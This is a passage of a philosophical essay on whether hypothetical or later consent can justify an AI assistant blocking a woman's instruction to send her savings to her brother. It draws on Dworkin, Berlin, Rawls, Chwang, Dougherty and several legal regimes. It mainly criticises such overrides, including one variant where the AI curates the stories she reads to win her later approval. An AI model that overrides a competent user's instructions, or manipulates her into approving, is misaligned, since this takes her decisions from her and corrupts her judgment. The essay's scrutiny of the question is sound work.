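In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would want to drink himself. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

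The same correction applies to the restaurant example. A version of the woman who knew everything about the trade might buy the building and run the kitchen herself, which would be a terrible plan for the actual woman. If that informed version were advising her actual self, she might suggest giving her brother a quarter of the money as a gift and not expecting it back. That advice suits the actual woman, who cannot run a restaurant and could not bear to give him nothing.

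The adviser must also be able to convey its reasons to her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that Railton's informed self cannot want the actual person to have a desire that would be irrational for her. Whether a desire is rational for her depends on the particular way she could come to have it, so the adviser can recommend only what is supported by information it could reliably convey to her. Shemmer is writing about well-being, but the limit fits an AI closely. Suppose the AI has studied thousands of family loans and predicts, from patterns it can't put into words, that this one will end in bitterness. If it cannot give her a reason to believe the prediction, it would not be rational for her to change her mind, even if the prediction is correct, and an adviser with her interests at heart could not reasonably want her to.

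Pallikkathayil's absent colleague would say yes to lending his book but resents anyone taking it unasked. Enoch suggests asking what the man's ideal adviser would recommend for him as he is, rather than what he would say if asked. The adviser knows that nobody has asked and that the man minds this, so the adviser would recommend leaving the book on the shelf.

Criminal law can be more lenient than Pallikkathayil's colleague about borrowing books. An illustration in Indian Kanoon's *Section 403(b) in The Indian Penal Code, 1860* concerns someone who takes a book from a friend's library while the friend is away. If he believed he had the friend's implied consent to take it for reading, he has not committed theft, but if he later sells it for his own benefit, he is guilty of an offence. The excuse depends on an honest belief about what friends already allow each other, and it covers only the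 use he believed was allowed. The colleague could accept this rule and still feel that the borrower had wronged him.

The adviser solves these problems, but advice is different from consent. A patient whose wisest friend recommends surgery still has to sign the form herself. Moving from "she would agree" to "her adviser would recommend it" gives better evidence about what suits the woman, but it takes the argument further from anything resembling her permission.

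### A calmer or more rational woman

Suppose her brother called in tears at eleven at night, and ten minutes later she told the AI to send the money. Under the next condition, the AI considers what she would say on an ordinary morning, when she isn't distressed. People usually list calmness after full information, but imagining her calm changes her far less than imagining her fully informed, because she has been calm on most days of her life.

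If she would want to wait, the AI has a case for holding the payment overnight. Gerald Dworkin reaches a similar result for much graver decisions. He thinks rational people would not agree to an absolute ban on suicide, but would agree to some enforced waiting period, because everybody knows that fear and depression can pass. He imagines a board that must meet with the person, who does not need its approval. After the waiting period, the real person decides. If the woman gives the same instruction at nine the next morning, this condition gives the AI no further reason to hold the payment.

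In his best-known proposal, Dworkin argued that people can judge a paternalistic measure by asking whether fully rational people would accept it as protection. People know their own ignorance and weakness, he reasoned, so it is prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies". He expected fully rational people to insure against far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible decisions, decisions made under great pressure, and dangers that people know about but do not really feel. They would also want to protect goods such as health, which people need whatever their other aims. Because such a policy is close to a blank cheque, he wanted strict limits on it. The authorities must prove the harm and its probability to a high standard, and must use an alternative that does not restrict liberty if one exists, even if it is expensive.

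Savings are like health in this respect, and sending all of them away in one night is hard to undo. So the insurance argument might support a delay or a cap on single transfers, but it would hardly support a permanent refusal, because a warning is less restrictive. Dworkin's imagined agreement also rests on some actual consent to a system of government in which elected representatives may protect people's interests in limited ways, whereas the woman has not elected anyone at the company that runs her AI.

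Dworkin warned when he made his proposal that a dispute about what rational people would agree to may really be a dispute about values, especially where personal liberty is at stake. Two people can know everything about the lease and the accounts and still disagree about whether a rational woman would keep her pension or stand by her brother. They are using "rational" to express different views of what matters, and learning more about the woman will not settle who is right.

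Dworkin's treatment of the driver who finds seat belts too much bother shows how easily the imagined person can differ from the real one. He calls the driver's weighing irrational and predicts that his calculations will turn out inconsistent somewhere, but he assumes that the driver has the life plans of an average person. Without that assumption, the charge of inconsistency needs new evidence. Dworkin himself, by contrast, weighs the risks as everyone else does and still fails to buckle up. He thinks the argument for paternalism is stronger in his own case, since it would not impose a good that he rejects. The guilty sister resembles Dworkin, and the devoted sister resembles the driver, except that she may have more at stake. Dworkin thought a seat belt was a trivial restriction, unlike a ban on mountain climbing, which might take away part of a climber's idea of who he is. Helping her brother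 may be that important to the devoted sister.

An AI's better reasoning is not enough to justify overriding a person's choices. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg to argue that competence to run one's own life is a threshold. Once a person is above it, someone more gifted cannot call her incompetent by comparison and take over, even if she manages her affairs badly and would be better off under direction. Phipps-Morgan also rejects the view that people act autonomously only when they do what hypothetical rational persons would do. Under that standard, autonomy depends on what a person decides, not how she decides it, so most people would have very little autonomy to respect.

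### Berlin and the "real will"

Some idealist philosophers made an older argument that goes further than Dworkin's. They held that adults share many of the failings of children, so whoever interferes with them does only what they would do themselves if fully rational. On this view, the interference does not oppose their real will and so does not reduce their freedom at all. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin attacked this reasoning in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958).

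Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that such people are not being coerced, because a wiser self inside them has chosen the goal. This claim equates what someone would choose if he were something he is not, or not yet, with what he actually seeks and chooses, which Berlin called a "monstrous impersonation". Anyone who accepts it can dismiss all of a person's protests as coming from a lower self, and claim that the real self is content.

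This rules out one way of describing the block, but leaves open whether the AI may block the payment. The AI may say "I stopped you because I think you will lose everything", and she can then argue about whether it had good enough reason. It may not say "this is what you really wanted", which would leave her with nothing to argue about. Dworkin agreed that disguising the nature of an interference gains nothing. But he still based justified paternalism on consent, which makes his proposal much more vulnerable to Berlin's complaint than he seems to have thought, at least where "fully rational" means more than calm and informed.

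### This woman or a reasonable one

Van De Veer offered a narrower test in *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986). Roughly, interference with a competent person is justified if she would validly consent to it, supposing she knew the relevant circumstances and nothing substantially impaired her normal capacity to deliberate and choose. The test depends on her own religion and priorities, however odd, not on what a reasonable person would accept.

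Van De Veer allows the imagined person to be informed and calm, but not fully rational. This test lets the AI block the woman who does not know about the lease, and perhaps the woman on the phone at eleven at night, at least until morning. The devoted sister would refuse the block even when informed and calm, so the AI must pay, however foolish the investment. The guilty sister's case is less clear. She normally gives in to her brother, so an imagined version of her with only her normal capacities might well do so again, and the test would then let the payment through. Enoch's idea of non-alienation favors blocking it, because she would rather not have the urge to pay. Van De Veer's test also does not protect her sovereignty, her claim to have the final say, because it still replaces her real answer with an imagined one.

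In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) goes further than Van De Veer, because he thinks a person's present values can be mistaken by her own standards. He calls paternalism external when the paternalist measures a person's judgment against a standard that is not hers, as when a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks such beliefs are wrong. Paternalism is internal when the standard is her own judgment under suitable conditions. That judgment may reflect the settled values that are most deeply hers, or the values she would hold with a fuller imagination or a more coherent outlook.

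His main example is Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old father of three who breaks his neck in a riding competition. He is paralysed from the neck down and will need a ventilator for life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier he had considered exactly this kind of accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to keep the ventilator running for now can say she is appealing to his values, not her own.

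Ben-Moshe adds a second requirement, that Mr. R. could come to recognise the authority of those values by thinking it over. A change caused by a blow on the head or a conversion that bypassed his reason would not count. The intern may therefore delay disconnecting him, but she must not undermine his ability to deliberate. If he talks it through over an extended period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. Continuing to insist that his true self disagrees would be a mistake, or perhaps "mere bluff".

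That requirement gives the real man a way to prove the intern wrong, which the "real will" never did. It is still doubtful that the earlier Mr. R. is the truer one, because he spoke about paralysis as a healthy rider, and the man on the ventilator knows something about paralysis that the rider did not. Greater coherence does not always help us choose between them either. Ben-Moshe imagines a Jehovah's Witness who says he most values obeying God even at the cost of his life, and also most values seeing his daughter graduate. These values conflict, so a doctor may reasonably question his decision, but he could become consistent by giving up either one.

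If the woman had told her friends for twenty years that she would never touch her retirement money, and then tried to send all of it in a week, she would resemble Mr. R. The AI would have grounds to slow her down and talk to her, but would have to stop once she had thought it through. The devoted sister has no such record. To get her consent, the AI has to use the strongest condition and imagine her with better values, which put her own old age before her brother's hopes. That imagined woman would agree to the block. But if the AI can choose her values freely, it can imagine a version of her who agrees to anything, including the opposite of the block, so her agreement is no evidence for either.

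### What a German patient has to show

Under section 630h(2) of the German Civil Code, which took effect in 2013, a doctor has to prove that he properly informed the patient and obtained her consent. If he did not inform her properly, he may still argue that she would have agreed to the treatment if he had. This is close to the weakest condition, since the court imagines the same patient after a proper explanation.

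A patient can rebut a doctor's claim that she would have consented anyway without proving that she would have refused. She only has to make it plausible that, with the right information, she would have faced a genuine conflict about whether to go ahead. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, does not let judges decide this by asking what a reasonable patient would have done, and they normally have to hear her in person first. If she makes the conflict plausible, the doctor has to prove the claim. For example, a patient with bearable back pain, whose surgeon never mentioned a risk of paralysis, might say that she would have waited or asked for a second opinion. That can be enough, even if most patients would have had the operation.

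By this standard, the AI's case is shaky even in variant (a). The woman might say that she would have been torn if she had known about the lease, because her brother could have used the money to move to another site. She wouldn't need to show that this was a good idea.

A doctor who wins on this plea has still failed in his duty to inform. Many German lawyers explain the defence in terms of causation, since the patient would have had the treatment anyway and the doctor therefore does not owe damages for it. The defence is not always available. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice decided a case in which a patient had agreed to surgery by one particular doctor and a different one operated. The court did not allow the argument that the patient would have accepted the other surgeon, because this would have left little protection for his right to decide who operated on him. The woman who has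 told the AI to send the money is closer to this patient than to one who consented after an incomplete explanation.

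## Can approval given afterwards make an override permissible?

Subsequent consent relies on the agreement of the actual person rather than an imagined version of her. If the woman whose payment the AI blocked in the autumn says next spring that she accepts the block, nobody needs to argue about what she would have chosen had she been calmer or better informed. The money is hers, and she has given her answer. The difficulty is that she gave it months after the AI acted, and she had refused at the time.

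### From a parent's wager to Carter's condition

Gerald Dworkin introduced the idea in 1972, in a few sentences about children. He thought parents may restrict a child because the child cannot yet judge his own interests well. He called the parents' wager on the child's later agreement "future-oriented consent" and described it as "an important moral limitation" on this power. The idea therefore began as a limit on people who already had some right to interfere, and it gave nobody a right to interfere with adults. Carter remarked in 1977 that Dworkin had not developed the idea further.

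Dworkin treats a parent's restriction as a bet that the child will come to appreciate it, but he did not say whether the bet has to succeed or only has to be sensible. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, reads him as holding that the restriction is justified if the child comes to appreciate it and unjustified if he doesn't. Dworkin may have meant only that the parent has to bet in good faith and at reasonable odds. On either reading the bet is odd, because the parent stakes the child's freedom and not his own.

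Carter turned the idea into a condition that she claimed was both necessary and sufficient for justified paternalism. The core of it, as Van De Veer quotes it, is that the person either explicitly consents before the interference, or afterwards explicitly consents or is "disposed to consent", when asked or when given some relevant information.

The part about requests is harmless, because it covers someone who has already made up her mind but hasn't been asked. The part about information changes the theory. Suppose the man at Mill's unsafe bridge shakes off the officer, walks away furious and never learns what was wrong with the bridge. He would agree to the seizure if someone told him, so Carter's clause justifies it, even though he resents it until he dies. This is hypothetical consent, and the timing adds nothing, because the same information would have won his agreement before the seizure.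 Carter wanted to build on actual consent, but this clause is open to the objection about unused powers. Her theory is distinctive only where the person actually agrees later.

### Objections to late consent, and Chwang's replies

Van De Veer answered Carter two years later. He reasoned that a person who can give up a right has it until she does so. If the woman waives her claim in March, she still had it the previous October, when the AI ignored it. He found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could remove an earlier right, and wondered whether defenders of this view had to assume that later events can cause earlier ones.

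Chwang answers every critic of subsequent consent by arguing that their objections apply equally to prior consent, which everyone accepts. In reply to Van De Veer, he adds that people often have powers today because of what they will do later. For example, a borrower can get a loan now because of repayments she will make next year.

This does deal with backward causation. A bet placed on Monday can be a winning bet because of Saturday's race, without the race changing anything on Monday. But the loan is a poor model for an override. The bank owns the money, has decided to lend it, and bears the loss if its forecast is wrong. An AI that blocks the payment because it expects the woman to agree later is more like a customer who takes cash from the till because he is sure the bank will approve his loan. It takes a risk with a decision that is hers, after she has told it not to.

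Van De Veer's objection therefore holds without the metaphysics. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, uses an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff. If someone steals your property, your later approval does not turn the theft into borrowing. Gunderson explains that the timing matters because rights that include a power to consent keep other people out unless the holder lets them in. These rights would give her little protection if everyone had to wait and see what she eventually thought.

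Another worry, raised by Van De Veer, is that a person may be killed by lightning or a car before she can consent, and it seems strange that the morality of an act should depend on that. In a similar case from Husak, a father withholds ice cream from four-year-old Billy until he eats his vegetables. If a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to have a view, the father did not act wrongly.

Chwang replies that critics switch between two ways of judging acts, by how things turn out and by what the person acting could reasonably expect. Judged by outcomes, relying on prior consent can also go wrong, because someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed when she had refused. Judged by reasonable expectations, the tricked surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did someone who expected later consent from a person who died before giving it. Under either standard, he says,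 either both kinds of consent justify an act or neither does.

This reply answers the lightning objection, but it weakens Chwang's position considerably. He accepts that, if reasonable expectations are what count, consent itself confers no power and only the justified expectation of consent matters. The person's eventual agreement, which was supposed to be the advantage over hypothetical consent, then plays no part in the justification, which rests on a forecast. The surgeon's expectation also differs in kind from the AI's. The tricked surgeon tried to find out what her patient had decided and got it wrong, whereas the AI has correct information about what the woman has decided and predicts that she will decide something else.

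People also change their minds more than once. Kasachkoff (1994) considered a person who is grateful for an interference, later regrets it, and might change his mind again. She asked whether there was any limit to how often such reversals could alter the verdict on the interference. Chwang replies that people also change their minds repeatedly before an act. He argues that critics of subsequent consent can't solve this by counting only the last decision before the act, because a patient may refuse an operation while sober and then agree to it while drunk, just before it begins. And if critics may give priority to the last moment before the act, defenders may give priority to the first moment after it.

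Both sides do need some rule for choosing among a person's answers, and nobody has a very good one. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg would follow the decision the person made most voluntarily. Chwang tests this rule with an imaginary creature that has lived its whole life in a mental fog and loves its red hat. During one lucid five-minute spell, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders everyone to keep the hat away from it for good. Chwang doesn't know whether anyone should obey.

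But the problem is much bigger when approval comes after the act. With prior consent, a doctor in doubt can wait, and once she has acted, whether she had permission is settled. Later approval can keep changing. Suppose the woman accepts the block in March, resents it in June when her brother's new partner makes a profit, and no longer cares by December. If the block's permissibility depended on her answers, it would have been permissible, then wrong, then permissible again, though the block itself had not changed. Chwang might say that only a reasonable forecast of her answers matters, but then he has to say which answer the AI should forecast.

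Later judgments can also be rosy. Peter Gardner, writing about education, noted that adults tend to forget the misery of their schooldays and make light of children's suffering, which makes them readier to endorse what their elders did. Chwang replies that people are rosy about the future too, and agree to things without thinking about the drawbacks. That seems fair, and it means that rosiness is a reason to distrust some agreements made in advance as well as some later approval.

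The most serious objection concerns rape. Chwang describes a Don Juan who has sex with women despite their refusal because he has good reason to believe that they will change their attitude afterwards. Chwang first responds that most people imagine the women as glad afterwards, and gladness is not consent. He suggests that if a woman did not welcome the encounter in retrospect but honestly did not mind it, Don Juan's act was arguably permissible. This is very hard to accept, because he would still have ignored an equally clear refusal.

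Chwang's other response is better. He grants that Don Juan acts wrongly. But if a woman agreed yesterday and refuses now, a man who goes ahead also rapes her, and nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless. Chwang thinks both acts are wrong because a present refusal of sex normally outweighs consent given at another time. Don Juan's case therefore does not show that subsequent consent never counts.

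That reasoning is logically sound, but the principle is hard to confine to sex. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty describes Alfred, who asks a friend to pierce his ear and then loses his nerve on the day. Alfred always does this and always recovers his nerve, so the friend knows he will later say that the piercing would have been fine. The friend still may not pierce his ear. In another case, Bethany tells a friend that he can cross her lawn, then withdraws the offer because she wrongly believes he took her garden gnome. He can prove who took it and knows she will later say that he could have crossed, but he still has to stay off the lawn until she changes her mind.

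Dougherty concludes that, outside binding contracts, a person's present refusal takes priority over her past or future consent, provided that she refuses in a suitable state of mind. Other considerations can still outweigh her refusal. For example, someone fleeing a violent mob may cross Bethany's lawn despite her refusal, but the danger justifies this whether or not she will consent tomorrow.

If that is right, Chwang has saved subsequent consent, but not in a form that can justify overrides, since every override goes against a refusal. Late consent might still matter where nobody has refused, as in Chwang's example of a graduate student who cited a draft of his paper and asked permission afterwards. It does not help an AI that has received a clear instruction to pay. Bethany also resembles the woman in variant (a), because her friend can show her his proof.

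Chwang could reply that Dougherty has only described what people believe, and that nothing in the nature of consent makes the present special. Dougherty partly agrees. He rejects the simple explanation that respecting autonomy means respecting present refusals, since a decision Alfred made last week was also Alfred's. Instead, he looks for the explanation in the interests that a general rule serves. Alternative rules do look worse. If people could act on agreement they expected later, whoever felt surest about Alfred's character would be entitled to use the needle on him, and Alfred could stop them only by persuading them that they had misjudged him.

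### Glad to have missed the plane

The most influential example in this debate comes from Van De Veer. A gang knocks out a traveller, who misses his flight, and the plane explodes with everyone on board. He is grateful, but the gang still wronged him and he could reasonably press charges. Chwang accepts this but thinks it shows only that critics have confused consent with gratitude. He blames the early defenders for encouraging the confusion, because Dworkin wrote of what the child will "welcome" and Carter linked subsequent consent to approval. To be grateful for something, a person has to want it, but wanting and consenting can each occur without the other. You can agree to eat at a friend's favourite place while wishing you were at your own, and you can want the sun to shine without consenting to it.

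A defender of subsequent consent might object that the hoodlums and pranksters are too easy as counterexamples, because they did not know about the danger and were not trying to help. Husak's example avoids that problem. His imaginary first wife leaves him and breaks his heart. He later marries someone he loves more, and comes to think that the first wife did him a favour. If the division of their property depended on whether he had agreed to the separation, she plainly could not claim in court that his present happiness shows he consented.

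The cosmetic surgeon in Sun's (2025) *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* is even closer to an AI. A patient with a broken nose agrees to an operation to make it work again and clearly refuses any cosmetic changes. The surgeon is very good at predicting who will be happy with the results, so he reshapes the nose anyway. As he predicted, the patient loves it, and says he would have consented had he known how it would look. Both defences of an override therefore seem to apply. Sun judges that the surgeon seriously wronged the patient, and most readers will probably agree.

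Sun also discusses a real incident from a video that spread widely in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands on the edge of a canyon, attached to a rope swing, and repeatedly tells her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He pushes her and laughs. Jessica later explained that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she could not jump, and that she was glad he did. Sun admits that this makes Clayton look much less of a jerk, but she still thinks he wronged her. He looks better mainly because of Jessica's earlier request. If she had given no instruction and had only been glad afterwards, he would look about as bad as he does in the video.

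Dax Cowart's case is a harder test because his life was at stake. In 1973 a propane explosion in Texas killed his father and burned most of Cowart's body, leaving him blind and with badly damaged hands. He repeatedly asked to die and refused the excruciating treatments, but his doctors continued them for more than a year. Cowart later became a lawyer, married, and said that he was happy to be alive. But until his death in 2019 he held that the doctors should have respected his refusal. He said that even knowing how well his life would turn out, he would not want anyone to force the treatment on him again.

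Cowart would have said he was glad to be alive, and a careless listener might have recorded that as subsequent consent. He approved of the life he had but objected to being treated against his will. The defence from hypothetical consent also fails, at least for him, because he knew the outcome at first hand and still withheld his consent. His testimony doesn't prove that the doctors acted wrongly. Someone may think that saving a life outweighs even a refusal like his, but that person has to defend the treatment by the value of his life, and cannot treat his later happiness as consent.

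The woman's later feelings could be divided in the same way. If the restaurant fails, she will very likely be glad that she still has her savings, but she might still think it wrong for an assistant to refuse her instructions. An AI that asked only "Are you happy with how this turned out?" would not learn whether she did.

### Is consent a matter of not minding?

Chwang separates consent from gladness and proposes that consent is, at its core, an attitude of not minding. The person considers what someone did, or will do, and gives up her right to press charges or demand compensation, even if she would have preferred that he not do it. Chwang leaves open whether she has to express this attitude or only have it. Since a person can take this attitude before or after an act, he sees no mystery in subsequent consent.

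He protects the account against some obvious abuses. Having no attitude doesn't count as not minding, so silence alone doesn't establish consent. He also assumes the person is a calm, rational adult who isn't in a hurry. On his view, a customer who never complains about a blocked payment because the complaint form is too long has not consented.

Sun offers a counterexample that these safeguards don't rule out. Suppose the patient hates his new nose. He is upset, though not enough to sue, and after a few years his anger fades and he no longer minds. On Chwang's account he now consents, and the surgeon did nothing wrong. Sun finds this implausible, because whether the surgeon had consent cannot depend on how the patient comes to feel years later. Chwang could reply that the patient must decide not to mind, and that merely cooling down isn't a decision. This helps a little, but we can change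 the case so that the patient thinks it over and decides to let the matter go, and the surgery still seems no more justified.

Chwang wonders whether the attitude he has in mind might be forgiveness, though he isn't attached to the idea and admits that his intuition about it is weak. Accepting it would be a problem for the defence of overrides, because people forgive wrongs. Someone who forgives the surgeon implies that the surgeon did something wrong, whereas someone who consents beforehand leaves nothing to forgive. Gunderson similarly says that what looks like consent after the fact is closer to forgiveness or approval.

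A lender can cancel a friend's debt, but she cannot make it true that he never borrowed the money. Similarly, the woman can release the AI's makers from an apology or from paying for her losses, and she may have excellent reasons to do so, but her release settles only what they owe her from March onwards. For the defence from subsequent consent to succeed, her approval would have to change whether the AI was permitted to block the payment in October, and not minding does not seem able to do that.

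### Preferences at other times

John K. Davis, whom Chwang names as a rare ally, approached the problem through preferences instead of permissions. He argued in 2004 that respecting someone's autonomy does not always mean respecting what she wants now. Just as we can celebrate an event after it happens, we can respect a wish before or after someone has it. When a person has conflicting preferences at two different times, she may also have a third preference about which of them should win, and Davis thought this third preference should decide. People whose competence is declining tend to have this third preference earlier, as when someone writes a living will before dementia, while people whose competence is growing, such as children, may have it later.

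This is a good reconstruction of Dworkin's wager. The grown child compares the boy who wanted only ice cream with the adult who values his health, and sides with the adult. The reconstruction also fits a patient who fights off nurses while delirious and, once recovered, wants them to have ignored her. But Davis's examples depend on a change in competence, and the woman with the savings is as competent in October as she will be in March. If she is the devoted sister of variant (b), she already thinks the preference she gave the AI should win. The guilty sister, who wishes she could say no to her brother, has a third preference that favours the block, though she already has it, so an AI acting on it would not need her to agree later.

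Husak thinks it is a mistake to look for consent at all. When a father withholds ice cream from four-year-old Billy, the boy objects loudly, but nobody who approved of the father's decision changes their mind. Husak says the restriction is reasonable because it interferes very little, health is plainly valuable, the plan is likely to work, a four-year-old is in a bad position to judge, and a father is the right person to step in. All five are matters of degree. Husak considers Billy's later consent irrelevant, even if his father could predict it perfectly.

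Husak makes the same claim against prior consent, using the programmes in which American gamblers ask casinos to keep them out. In New Jersey a gambler could choose a year, five years or life, and could not cancel the exclusion early. Suppose Smith signed up for life, then comes back years later and tells the manager that he has got over his problem. Jones is exactly like Smith except that he never signed up. Husak tentatively thinks the manager should treat the two men alike, by asking what is reasonable, though Husak admits he doesn't know the answer in either case.

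That conclusion seems too strong. Jones could fairly ask the manager what business it is of his, but Smith has less of a complaint because he once made it the manager's business. Husak partly concedes this, saying that if consent matters anywhere, it matters to his fifth criterion, who is entitled to interfere, though he is unsure whether to keep that criterion. For an AI, it may be the most important of the five. A company's financial assistant lacks the standing to interfere that the woman's father might have. She would have given it standing if she had asked it last year to stop her from lending to family, but her thanks next spring would come too late to give it that standing in October.

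The block also does badly on the other criteria. She is a competent adult, and refusing to move any of her savings is a much larger interference than delaying dessert, though protecting her old age is a valuable aim and the AI may be likely to achieve it. Husak would have the AI's makers argue about these facts openly. Pope (2005) reaches a similar view about public policy in *Monstrous Impersonation*. He argues that consent-based defences of restricting a person's fully voluntary choices for her own good tend to be either incoherent or without moral force, and that the few which avoid both problems rest on benefiting her. He concludes that policymakers should weigh the benefit against the lost liberty instead of trying to show that she agreed.

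Sun would resist weighing benefits too freely where someone's body is involved. She argues that the power to consent protects a person's bodily integrity as well as her considered plans. Bodily integrity here means her experience of her own body at the moment when someone acts on it, which is why a refusal made in panic still counts. Sun imagines a woman who has asked her family to commit her to hospital if she ever becomes suicidal, but who begs them not to when the time comes. Sun thinks they should go ahead, and that the awful feeling they are left with is something like guilt, because they have done the right thing but have also gone against someone who was pleading with them. If she is right, an override can be right all things considered and still leave the person with a complaint about it. The woman's later approval might then comfort her family, but they would have acted rightly without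 it.

Sun restricts her argument to the body and allows that consent about property may follow different rules, since people give gifts that they cannot take back. So her account does not directly protect the woman's savings, and Dougherty's lawn example is the better parallel.

### Asking afterwards in medicine and in law

Two existing practices allow people to act first and ask later, and both seem at first to support subsequent consent. Chwang mentions that his argument could justify one of them, research in emergency medicine. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot consent, and the trial drug must be given within minutes, so researchers enrol her and seek what they call deferred consent when she recovers.

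Article 35 of the European Union's Regulation 536/2014 on clinical trials sets out when investigators may enrol a patient in a trial and seek consent afterwards. A sudden, serious condition must have left the patient unable to consent, and there must be no time to get consent from her legal representative. There must be scientific grounds for expecting the trial could benefit her directly, and it may add only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. The investigator must also certify that he knows of no objection she expressed beforehand.

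That last condition rules out all overrides. If she had told her doctor that she never wanted to take part in a trial, and the investigator knew it, he could not enrol her on the ground that she would probably agree later. Deferred consent applies to the unconscious patient who has expressed no wish either way, which is also the case where hypothetical consent was strongest.

When a patient is enrolled in a trial while unconscious, the consent that researchers "defer" is mostly consent to what happens after she wakes up. The investigator must then ask her, without undue delay, whether she will continue in the trial, and she can leave. If she refuses, he must tell her that she may also object to the use of the data he has already collected. She cannot refuse the dose she has already had. If the legal conditions were met when the doctor gave it, the dose was lawful and stays lawful even if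 she says no.

In the law of agency, approval given afterwards can take effect retroactively. An agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and sometimes exceeds the principal's instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law, describes how the principal can later ratify such an act, giving it the same legal effect as if the agent had had authority from the start. A principal can ratify even an act she had forbidden, which makes ratification the closest thing in law to what defenders of subsequent consent want.

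Suppose the AI had not only blocked the payment but also put the savings into a five-year bond in the woman's name, and suppose the law treated it as her agent. She could ratify the purchase or reject it, but her approval would bind her only if she knew the material facts. She would have to accept the whole deal, so she could not keep the interest and refuse the lock-in. She also could not wait four years to see how the bond performed, because it is too late to ratify once circumstances have changed so much that doing so would be unfair to the seller. These rules deal with Kasachkoff's puzzle about changes of mind by giving the principal one informed decision within a limited time and holding her to it.

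The woman's approval also gives the agent no legal protection if the agent obtained it by misrepresentation or she gave it only to avoid a loss. If she keeps the bond because selling it early would cost her a large penalty, she can still claim against whoever put her in that position. Many people who accept an override afterwards may likewise be doing so only to avoid a loss.

Even so, ratification does not show that the agent acted properly at the time, because he broke his duty to stay within his instructions. The principal's approval gives the transaction its legal effects and normally releases him from her claims. Chwang's attitude of not minding could achieve about the same at most. Ratification also presupposes that she was free to refuse. If she refuses, the bond isn't hers, and the agent is usually liable to the seller for claiming an authority he didn't have, and to her for any loss.

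The block leaves her with less to refuse than the bond would. If she objects the next morning and her brother still needs the money, she can send it, which undoes nearly all of the block's effects. If she objects in March and another tenant has taken the building, the AI can only record her complaint. The parent in Dworkin's wager stakes the child's freedom and loses nothing himself if he is wrong. Agency law puts the loss on the person who acted without permission. On that model, a company whose AI held back payments because it expected her to be thankful later would owe the woman whatever the delay had cost her, so it would have a reason to ask her first.

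## What if the override itself produces the later approval?

The objections to late consent would hold even if the woman had changed her mind on her own. But in variant (c), the AI spent the winter after the block persuading her, partly by choosing which stories about failed restaurants she saw, so her gladness in the spring is induced approval.

### How the argument goes in a circle

Later approval is normally evidence that the block was good for the person, because she might have withheld it. Suppose the AI keeps quiet after the block, and she has an 80 per cent chance of approving if the block was good for her and a 20 per cent chance if it was bad. Approval is then four times as likely after a good block as after a bad one, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should end up 80 per cent confident that the block was good. Now suppose the AI instead spends the winter persuading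 her, which raises the chance of approval to 95 per cent in both cases. Her approval is then no evidence that the block was good, however sincere it is.

So the override, or the treatment that comes with it, gives her a new standard, and that standard favours the override. She would have approved whether the block was good or bad. The argument is circular only if both steps hold. Piano lessons change how a child hears music, but plenty of adults still resent the hours of practice, so when others approve, their approval is some evidence that the lessons were good.

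This circularity is a more serious problem for the defence from subsequent consent, which treats her approval as permission and not only as evidence. If the AI can get her to approve of whatever it does, it can give itself permission to do anything, and her power to refuse protects her only from an AI that is bad at persuasion. It could have sent her savings to a stranger's restaurant and spent the winter winning her approval for that instead.

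*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) describes justifying an intervention by the approval it produces as a bad form of bootstrapping. In its example, a psychiatrist defends giving a patient a treatment that will change her beliefs by saying she will be glad of it, but the only reason he can give for her future gladness is that he will have treated her. This explains her gladness without justifying the treatment.

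### Rawls and the two converts

Rawls had already seen the problem when he discussed paternalism. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains that the people in his original position know they may turn out to be children, fall ill, or lose their reason. They therefore agree that others may sometimes act for them, provided that whoever does so can argue that the person will accept the decision once he has developed or recovered his powers of reason. This is close to Gerald Dworkin's wager, but Rawls denies that such acceptance is enough.

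Rawls imagines two people in full possession of their reason who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Someone subjects them, against their wishes, to a psychological process that converts each to the other's view. In time, both conscientiously accept their new beliefs. Rawls holds that nobody may treat them this way.

The exchange makes a better example than a single conversion would. Suppose one person was a Catholic and the other an atheist. If later acceptance justified the process, it would justify both conversions. Their acceptance therefore cannot show that either belief was the better one to hold.

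Rawls adds two conditions. The person's reason and will must be evidently failing or absent, and the intervention must follow the principles of justice and what those intervening know of her more permanent aims and preferences. If they know too little, they should go by primary goods, the things people want whatever else they want. Without these limits, he warns, paternalism would permit "assaults on one's convictions and character" by any method likely to secure consent later.

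Both conditions concern the person as she was before anyone acted, so nothing the AI does over the winter can help meet them. The woman in variant (c) had read the accounts and could explain her decision, so it is hard to find an evident failure of reason. If she is the devoted sister, the block also goes against her settled aims. The guilty sister is a harder case, because Rawls mentions infirmities of will as well as of reason.

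Howard thinks Rawls moves too quickly, because all our values have causes. If a treatment just implants the patient's acceptance, that acceptance adds little. But if she has developed her new views over years and can defend them with reasons, it is not obvious why the treatment's role in her history should discredit them. This is a fair point about values in general, but Howard is writing about parents, who have to shape a child's values somehow and have the authority to do it, whereas Rawls's two adults already had convictions that someone took away.

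### Does the route matter?

Carter saw part of the danger and excluded consent produced by brainwashing. She was surely right to do so, but the exclusion needs an account of what brainwashing is. If the word means any influence that makes consent worthless, the exclusion doesn't help identify which consent is worthless.

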